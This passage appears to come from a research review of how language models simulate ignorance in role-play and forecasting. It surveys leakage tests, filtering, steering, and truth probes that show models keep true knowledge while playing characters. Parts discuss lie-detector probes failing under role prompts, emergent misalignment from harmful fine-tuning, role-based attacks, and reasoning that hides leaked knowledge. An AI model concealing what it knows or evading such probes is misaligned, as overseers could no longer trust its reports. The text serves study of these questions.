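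### Forecasting from an earlier date

To test how well a model forecasts events without waiting years for the outcomes, some researchers tell it to act as if the date were earlier and ask about events that have happened since then. The test is fair only if the model can ignore what it knows about the outcomes.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with simpler questions. It gave three models an artificial knowledge cutoff, a date after which they should know nothing. The models changed their answers about 82.5% of the time when the questions asked directly about a later fact, such as who the US president was, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

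A forecast usually depends on many such indirect clues. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. For 201 questions, the outcome came before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably seen it. For the other 276, it came after all the models' training data ended, so they really didn't know it. (The paper gives the total as both 470 and 477.) If the models could simulate ignorance, they should have done equally well on both groups.

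They did much better on the questions whose outcomes they had probably seen. The researchers measured the difference with the Brier score, for which lower is better:

gap = Brier score under real ignorance − Brier score under simulated ignorance

Without the instruction, the models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, a gap of 0.13. The instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving about 0.07. A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a 51% chance would score 0.24, one who gave it 59% would score about 0.17, and one who gave it 67% would score 0.11. With the instruction, the models did about as well as the 59% forecaster, who has only a modest hint about each answer.

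Two comparisons count against the possibility that the newer questions were simply harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference less than a sixth the size of the models' remaining gap. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

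The instruction worked best for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

### Whether reasoning helps

Li and colleagues write that asking for step-by-step reasoning narrows the gap, but this is clear only when the prompt has no cutoff instruction. With the instruction, asking for reasoning raised the average gap slightly, from 0.064 to 0.067 for the six ordinary models and from 0.086 to 0.097 for the three models trained to reason at length. An automated check found no knowledge of later events in over 98% of the written reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the leak that showed in the probabilities.

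One published example suggests that the questions were imperfectly sorted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, supposedly limited to 2022, cited a November 2024 report when estimating the chance of a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025. The paper presents this as a case of real ignorance, although it also says Gemini's training data ran to January 2025. If other questions had the same problem, the true gap is probably larger than reported.

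The researchers also argue that training a model to reason teaches it to justify an answer it already has without mentioning how it knows. They didn't test this, and three models are a small sample to generalise from. Evidence from other papers is mixed. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to about 70% of the indirect questions, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success rate on a filtered set of the same questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. Having it restate its cutoff in one short sentence before answering raised the rate to 64.6%.

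Part of the disagreement may arise because the tests require different kinds of answer. A model that thinks of the pandemic, then notices that it came after the cutoff, can answer "2020" instead of "2021". A forecast requires a probability, and a model that recognizes it shouldn't know the outcome still doesn't know what probability it would have given without that knowledge. Similarly, a model playing a layperson might give a suitably wrong answer while its confidence still depended on knowing the right one.

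Asai and colleagues also found that models have more trouble keeping to a limit near its boundary, as Bai and colleagues found with dead characters. Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether historical events had happened, with a cutoff before each event, so that it had to say no. It succeeded 70% of the time when the cutoff was one year before the event and 75% when it was nine years before. When the model restated the cutoff and then recalled a relevant fact with its date before answering, it succeeded about 90% of the time at both distances.

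### Speech a character could not hear or understand

In these tests, the model has to withhold something it learned in training. In games and simulations, the information it has to withhold is often in the prompt instead. The system records everything that happens in a scene and passes the record to the model, along with notes on what each character can hear and understand.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 such scenes. In one example, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who doesn't know Spanish what they said. Each scene has a twin that is identical except for the hidden object and place. This makes it possible to correct for guesses:

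net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

Net use is the percentage of replies that name the scene's own fact minus the percentage that name its twin's. If 75% of replies named the scene's own fact and 3% named the twin's, net use would be 72 points. The subtraction cancels out guesses, because a character who knows nothing is as likely to guess "the warehouse" in one twin as in the other.

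In the main experiment, 11 open-weight models of up to 40 billion parameters averaged a net use of 66.7 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72.2 for speech it couldn't hear. Every model scored above 45 in both conditions. When the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, net use for speech in an unknown language was still 52.7 points. In other scenes, the hidden fact also affected where characters chose to search, so a character could act on information without mentioning it.

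Most of the models understood the limit. When Zhang asked them out of character whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes. Counting only the scenes where a model was right left net use almost unchanged, at 68.4 points. For unheard speech, nine models were right that often. The other two often misread the note that the speech was inaudible, which explains some of their leaks. Sometimes a model stated the limit and broke it in the same reply. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then mentioned the parking lot where the envelope was.

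Stating the limit more clearly helped, but not enough. The main prompt only listed the languages the character knew. Adding a sentence that the character didn't speak the language in question lowered net use by 32.7 points, but net use for six models was still between 39 and 69.

Most proprietary models did far better. The table shows net use in points for six of them and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The last two columns come from a test of how much the format matters. The test started with a much shorter prompt and replaced four of its features, including the character description and the layout of the notes, with those of the main prompt.

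| Model | Not understood, main prompt | Not heard, main prompt | Not heard, short prompt | Not heard, short prompt with four features replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
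| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

When the character could understand the speech, the proprietary models used it in at least 99% of replies, so they weren't just saying less. They were also tested only on the question about what was said, the one that produced the most leaks in the smaller open models.

Good results with one prompt may not carry over to another, so a developer who tests only one could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a model. With the short prompt, Gemma-4-31B didn't leak unheard speech at all, but changing only the layout of the notes raised its net use of that speech to 62 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing only the character description raised net use from 9 to 68 points.

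Extended reasoning had uneven effects here too. It lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use for speech in a language the character didn't know from 26.0 points to 3.0, but made no difference on average across seven open models. Telling the open models to write the character's line as the scene's author, instead of playing the character, lowered net use by only 6 points. Zhang suggests that models have learned to continue a scene using all the information in it, because fiction often tells readers what its characters missed.

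### Keeping the information away from the model

The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could perceive. In Zhang's tests, a program replaced each hidden event with a description of what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Average net use of the hidden information in the open models fell from 60.7 points to zero. This drop was almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a fact it never received. More usefully, the characters still used permitted information as often as before. When the program instead deleted hidden events entirely, characters mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies.

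Asking the model to do the filtering was less reliable. When a model first listed what the character could perceive and then answered from the list, net use fell by about 65% on average. Models that wrote accurate lists leaked almost nothing in their answers, but six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases.

Tang and colleagues used the same approach for characters from novels. Their system labels each fact in a book with the characters who could know it, and retrieves only those facts for the character who is speaking. The system correctly declined 81.2% of the questions that the character could not know the answer to, but 49.8% when the researchers kept the facts and ignored the labels. The model declined 10.0% when it used an ordinary search of the whole book, compared with 38.2% without any search.

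The full system had an advantage, though, because the same labels control what it retrieves and determine which questions count as beyond the character's knowledge. Its score might be lower with independent labels.

This remedy, like Balog and Bakken's removal of the text, helps little with roles such as a toddler or a layperson, whose limits mostly concern general knowledge rather than anything in the prompt.

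### Training and editing the model

The alternative is to change the model. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "character hallucination" for a character showing knowledge that doesn't fit its identity or era. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model for each of nine characters, including Beethoven and Cleopatra, on about 1,600 scenes that another model had written for that character. In a few "protective" scenes, someone presses the character about a subject it couldn't know, such as programming in Python, and the character is baffled. The researchers report that the copies also professed ignorance when asked new questions of this kind. They describe this as pretending, since the copies still have the original model's knowledge.

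Training can also address cutoff dates. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) uses written critiques that mark an answer as wrong if it relies on later knowledge, even if the answer is true.

Liu, An and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me What You Don’t Know*, edited a model's internal activity while it was answering. They recorded the activity h for questions a character should reject and for ordinary questions, and averaged the differences to get a direction d at each layer:

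d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ, reject − hᵢ, ordinary)

After removing the parts of d that varied most between questions, they added a multiple of it to the activity for any new question that already pointed that way:

h ← h + λd, if the cosine similarity of h and d exceeds a threshold

Replies were scored from 0 to 2. Across four small models, editing raised the average score from 1.44 to 1.54 and barely changed the score on ordinary questions, which went from 1.87 to 1.86. Fine-tuning raised the average nearly as much but made the models worse at ordinary questions.

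The hardest questions were about events in the character's own story that the character hadn't witnessed. Editing raised the average score on these from 0.94 to 1.07, while the better of two fine-tuning methods reached 1.15. Human raters, who judged only one of the models, gave it 1.02 on these questions both with and without editing. Probes also had trouble distinguishing these questions from ordinary ones. If the model doesn't represent a question as out of bounds, its activity may not point toward rejection strongly enough for editing to work.

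By contrast, the models rarely had trouble when someone asked a model playing Gandalf about Harry Potter. GPT-4o scored 1.99 on questions like this, which seems to conflict with its poor results in Han and colleagues' test. The test formats may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues let the model reply freely and gave it a character profile that included the limits of the character's knowledge, while Han and colleagues made it choose from five options.

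*Time Travel Engine* (2026) also edits the model's internal activity, shifting it toward a historical era, and reports fewer leaks of later knowledge while the model keeps facts that belong to the period. Other researchers avoid the problem by never giving the model the later knowledge. *TimeCapsule* (2026) trains a model from scratch on texts from 1800 to 1875, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lets people question a model whose knowledge stops at 1930. This works for a limit set by a date, but a model trained on the period's literature and parliamentary records would still know far more than a layperson in 1850, who hadn't read most of what was in print.

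## What the model represents as true while it plays a role

When Raphael correctly works out that 295 apples are left, the model has clearly kept knowledge that the character lacks. Successful role-play is harder to interpret. If a simulated four-year-old says that plants take in oxygen, the model may still represent carbon dioxide as the right answer, or the role may have changed what it represents as true. The reply is the same either way, so researchers have looked for the difference in the model's internal activity.

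### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a linear probe, like the ones Miao and Ungar used to find separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence, but it sorts statements into true and false. To train one, a researcher gives the model many simple statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Germany", and records the activity a at the end of each, at one layer of the model. A program then looks for weights w and a constant b that give the true statements high probabilities and the false ones low probabilities:

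P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w·a + b

The raw score s is positive when the activity looks more like it does for true statements than for false ones. Once the weights are fixed, the researcher can score new statements with and without a role prompt. If "plants take in carbon dioxide" still scores as true when the model is playing a child, the model has probably kept the information.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used such probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B while the models played 15 historical roles. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The researchers chose historical roles because historians know roughly what these people believed, and the models have reliably learned the modern facts that contradict those beliefs.

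The main comparison uses two sets of false statements for each role: 120 that the character would have believed and 120 that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changes only what the model says, the probe should score both kinds of falsehood alike. If it changes what the model represents as true, the probe should start to score the aether statement as true, but not the one about the Sun.

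The role prompt described the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge. Llama always answered as the character when asked for a name, birthplace, era, occupation or most important person, and Qwen did so 96.3% of the time. These are easy questions for a model that has just read a description of the character. On open-ended questions, a judge gave Llama's prompted characters an average of 59 out of 100 for staying in character. The average rose to 86.8 after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers per role.

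### Two scales for one probe

Sturgeon and colleagues report the probe results on two scales, and a number on one can't be compared directly with a number on the other. The first scale uses the raw score s. A long prompt shifts the scores of all kinds of statements, so the researchers compare the shifts:

protection gap = (change in s for believed falsehoods) − (change in s for rejected falsehoods)

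With prompting, Llama's gap was +0.86 on average and positive for all 15 roles. Adding the role prompt lowered the scores of falsehoods the role believes by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for falsehoods it rejects and 2.38 for simple truths. Because the scores of believed falsehoods also fell, the positive gap doesn't mean that claims such as the existence of the aether came to look true.

The breakdown is weaker evidence than the +0.86 gap. The breakdown comes from layer 30 of the model's 80, where a probe trained on plain text can't distinguish true statements from false ones in chat format. The gap comes from layer 56, where the same kind of probe ranks a true statement above a false one 92% of the time.

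The second scale runs from the average score of false statements, F, to the average score of true ones, T:

z = (s − F) / (T − F)

A typical falsehood has a z of 0 and a typical truth has a z of 1. The lift is the rise in z, so a lift of 0.05 is a twentieth of the distance from a typical falsehood to a typical truth.

Sturgeon and colleagues don't report prompting's effect on Llama on this second scale, but it can be roughly estimated. For one of their training methods, the gap at layer 56 is +0.56 in raw scores and +0.04 on the second scale. If both figures come from the same measurement, prompting's raw gap of +0.86 converts to about +0.06. For Qwen, they report a prompting gap of +0.033 on the second scale, and the gap was positive for only 9 of the 15 roles. The models took on a new name and biography, but the character's false beliefs moved only a few hundredths of the way toward truth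 relative to other falsehoods.

Some of that movement may have little to do with the particular character. In another version, the researchers replaced the role prompt with 32 questions and answers about the person's life. Llama's gap was +0.88 with the right person's biography, +0.67 with facts from the other roles' biographies, and +0.33 to +0.36 with encyclopedia facts about unrelated topics. Sturgeon and colleagues write that these controls "do not reproduce the effect", but other people's biographies reproduced three-quarters of it. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap. (The Llama figures match those for layer 30, so the same caution applies.)

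### Whether the character stands by its beliefs

The researchers also tested how firmly a character held its beliefs. They placed a false claim in the model's turn, as if the character had said it, and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

Sturgeon and colleagues give an example in which a model fine-tuned to play Darwin asserts that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, it withdraws the claim while staying in the role, saying "I confess I am no physicist" and admitting that it shouldn't have spoken with such certainty.

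The fine-tuned Llama characters stood by 64.9% of the true statements that people of their era accepted, 14.2% of the false statements that those people accepted, and 0.5% of the falsehoods they should have rejected from the start. Characters that relied on a prompt alone stood by their false beliefs even less often. Withdrawing a belief could be good role-play, since the role prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, but modesty would not by itself explain why the fine-tuned characters stood by true beliefs so much more often than false ones.

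A real Victorian couldn't have known which of his beliefs later science would overturn, so we would expect him to defend the false ones about as readily as the true ones, unless he had other reasons to doubt them. How firmly the simulated characters defend a belief depends on modern knowledge, even when their first answers don't reveal it. This resembles the metacognition leakage in simulated pupils, who notice errors they should be unable to see. It also suggests that a simulated layperson could give a suitably wrong answer and still be better calibrated than a real layperson would be.

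Among the fine-tuned characters' false beliefs, a higher probe score correlates weakly (0.21) with surviving a challenge. Beliefs scoring one standard deviation below average survived about 7% of the time, and those one standard deviation above survived about 27% of the time. These scores also come from layer 30.

### Training that changes more

Sturgeon and colleagues compared this light fine-tuning with two stronger kinds of training. In Open Character Training, they write a short description of a character's voice and worldview and have another model answer questions as that character. They train the target model to prefer those answers to its own, then train it on self-descriptions written in character.

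The other kind of fine-tuning used narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and wasn't meant to teach a character. A model trained this way may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After this training, 6% of Llama's answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none. The researchers tested Llama on 13 categories of statements, including denials of historical atrocities, conspiracy theories and simple facts.

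| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from them | Reported lift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 in-character answers | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.124 |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

The last column mixes different measures. The figure for Open Character Training is the lift of believed falsehoods minus the lift of rejected ones, at layer 30. At layer 56, this difference is +0.201, compared with −0.029 for the lighter fine-tuning, so the two methods seem to differ. But these figures rely on a new probe for each trained model. With the original model's probe, the difference for Open Character Training falls to +0.04.

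Training on bad advice changes what the probe reads, but less broadly than the +0.28 suggests, because that figure is the average for only two of the 13 categories, denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The average lift across all 13 is about 0.11 for Llama and 0.04 for Qwen, and Qwen's is no larger than its lift from light fine-tuning. The behavioural figures in that row do cover all 13 categories, and the model defended falsehoods at high rates even about simple facts.

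Open Character Training also affected true statements that the character's era would have rejected, such as the claim that the continents drift. In Llama, these statements scored lower on the probe's scale, and the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Prompting and light fine-tuning caused no significant drop of this kind. The effect on true statements is probably the more relevant result for low-expertise roles, because a child usually lacks a true belief rather than holding a well-documented false one.

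### From Darwin to a four-year-old

It is tempting to conclude that a model playing a child still "knows" the answers it gets wrong. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The default model represents "plants take in carbon dioxide" as true.
2. A role prompt can change a model's answers while hardly changing what it represents as true.
3. A prompt to play a four-year-old works like a prompt to play Darwin in this respect.
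4. Therefore, when the simulated child says "oxygen", the model still represents carbon dioxide as the right answer.

An experimenter can check the first premise for any question by asking the model that question without the role and applying a probe. The second premise depends on whether the probe measures truth, and there are reasons to doubt that it always does.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. After light fine-tuning, Llama's believed falsehoods had a z of 0.43, up only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, more than a third of the way to truth, before the model had a role. But believed and rejected falsehoods had nearly the same scores at the start, which they shouldn't have if the probe simply tracked what sounded right to a Victorian. They also trained a second probe to separate believed from rejected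 falsehoods, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe isn't just detecting what the character would say.

A further problem is that the probe was applied to statements in the user's turn. It therefore measured how the model represents a claim made to Darwin, which may differ from how it represents a claim Darwin makes. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the model's turn doesn't change the results much. But *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary truth probes often classified false facts as true after a prompt had introduced them. The results may conflict because a prompt meant to implant a fact gives the model a reason to accept it, while the published Darwin prompt never mentions the aether.

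The best evidence for the second premise comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which tested probes on answers that the models had written themselves. The researchers had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Ptolemaic astronomer, and collected 8,916 answers from the characters and the default assistant. Because a probe could tell the characters' answers from the assistant's just by detecting the role prompt, they also placed the assistant's true answer and the character's false answer after the same role prompt.

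Many existing probes failed this test. One dropped from an AUROC of 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the false answer above the true one. A probe trained on plain statements, much like Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, reached an AUROC of only 0.607 on Llama 3.3 70B. It may have used a less suitable layer, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that this kind of probe works in chat format only at deeper layers.

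One problem is that probes can score a statement as true because it follows instructions. In one check, the model was told to work out 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. All but one of the older probes tended to score the wrong answer in the requested format, "[11]", above the right answer in parentheses, "(13)". A statement that Darwin would endorse also follows the instruction to be Darwin, so some of the protection gap could reflect instruction-following. In that case, the role changed what the model represents as true even less than the gap implies.

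Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples in which following the instruction meant giving a false answer. When true and false answers were compared under the same role prompt, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on the two Gemma models. The models therefore still contained information that separates true answers from false ones while they played people who denied the truth. The researchers caution that they have probably not found every confounder. One older probe passed all three of their checks on Gemma 4 almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the role-play test.

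Two other studies support that caution. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe learns, and that probes trained without the instruction don't transfer consistently. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for several kinds of truth transferred well to one another in Llama 3.3 70B but failed to detect lies told to please the user. A low probe score in a new setting may therefore mean that the probe has stopped working. This could also explain the poor results from Bai and colleagues' probes of death and time.

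### Whether a child is like Darwin

No study here tests the third premise. Historical figures wrote books full of confident false claims, so assertions that the aether exists appear many times in the training data. Four-year-olds leave little writing, so the model may have to invent a child's errors, perhaps by starting from the right answer and changing it, which would require keeping that answer available. It might also stop computing the answer once it has selected "I don't know" as its reply.

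To compare such roles, Lu and colleagues averaged a model's activity over its responses in each role to get one vector per role, then looked for the directions along which these vectors differ most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. In Llama, the second direction runs from collective entities such as a swarm or a hive to a group that includes the teenager, the amateur, the fool, the comedian and the procrastinator. The first three suggest low expertise, but the last two need not, and the researchers interpret the direction as running from the collective to the individual.

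The researchers' questions probably would not have revealed a knowledge dimension even if one existed. A typical question asked how the character views people who take credit for others' work, and a teenager and a professor might answer that differently without either knowing more. The researchers compared versions from before and after post-training for only one model. In that model, the main direction, which has the default Assistant at one extreme, was already present before post-training, and the vectors for individual roles were almost identical in the two versions.

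Moving a model along this main direction changes how fully it takes on a role. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen 3 32B named the company that developed it. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. In a separate test, they limited how far the activity could move from the Assistant, which cut harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests. This is some evidence that character and ability can vary separately. A more useful test for low-expertise roles would push a model toward the teenager or the amateur, then measure both its exam scores and the output of a truth probe.

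Repeating Sturgeon and colleagues' comparison using things children say would be a practical way to test the third premise directly. The test would include falsehoods that a small child might believe, such as "the moon follows our car", and falsehoods that most would reject, such as "the moon is a kind of dog". It would also need true statements that the child has never heard, because those are what a child would meet on an exam.

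Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the information is present, not that the model used it when choosing "oxygen". An experimenter could test this by removing the truth direction from the model's activations and asking again. If the simulated child had been avoiding the right answer on purpose, it should now say "carbon dioxide" more often, but its answers should barely change if it had simply been producing what children tend to say.

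### Whether there is a single believer

Saying "the model still knows" suggests that someone behind the role has the right answer in mind. Marks and colleagues describe several views of what might be there. On the actor view, one character plays another, so the knowledgeable Assistant is pretending to be the four-year-old. On the operating-system view, the network only runs characters, much as a computer runs programs, and has no beliefs or aims of its own. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network itself has alien goals and uses the characters as masks.

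They illustrate the difference with a model that must deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could play Alice, who knows what happened but pretends not to, or switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, so that no character is lying. The reply could be the same in both cases, and the network contains the facts either way. A truth probe that finds those facts while the model is playing a child therefore doesn't show whether the child is hiding knowledge or doesn't have it.

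Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give stronger grounds for doubting that a model has one fixed set of beliefs. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few reversed answers. The probe's readings flipped, and it now classified false answers as factual.

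That probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a second probe on opposite-day examples as well, so that it stayed correct when the instruction reversed the answers. They used it on conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness or comes to describe itself as a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but flipped for questions about the conversation's topic, even when the model was only reading a conversation that another model had produced. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth.

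This conflicts with Sturgeon and colleagues' view that a role changes little about what the model represents as true, though a long conversation may change more than a short role prompt does. Lampinen and colleagues also found a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented the context as a science fiction story. A prompt that says "You are a 4-year-old" also makes the role explicit, so it may leave the model's representation of facts unchanged. Many of the statements that flipped were about the model itself, such as whether it has subjective experiences, and the right answers to these are less settled than the answer to what plants take from the air.

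If long conversations overwrote the facts relevant to a role, simulated pupils should stick to their profiles more reliably as a lesson goes on. Xu and colleagues found the opposite with Raphael, a simulated pupil who broke his profile more often within a conversation than on a single question. A teacher's hints push the model toward the correct method, so this isn't a clean test, but the result gives no evidence that the model had stopped representing how to borrow in subtraction.

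The disagreement also affects what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying as contradicting what the default assistant would say, because a false answer can mislead a user regardless of what produced it. By that definition, the simulated child who says "oxygen" is lying. Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs to the characters, so on their account the child may be sincere.
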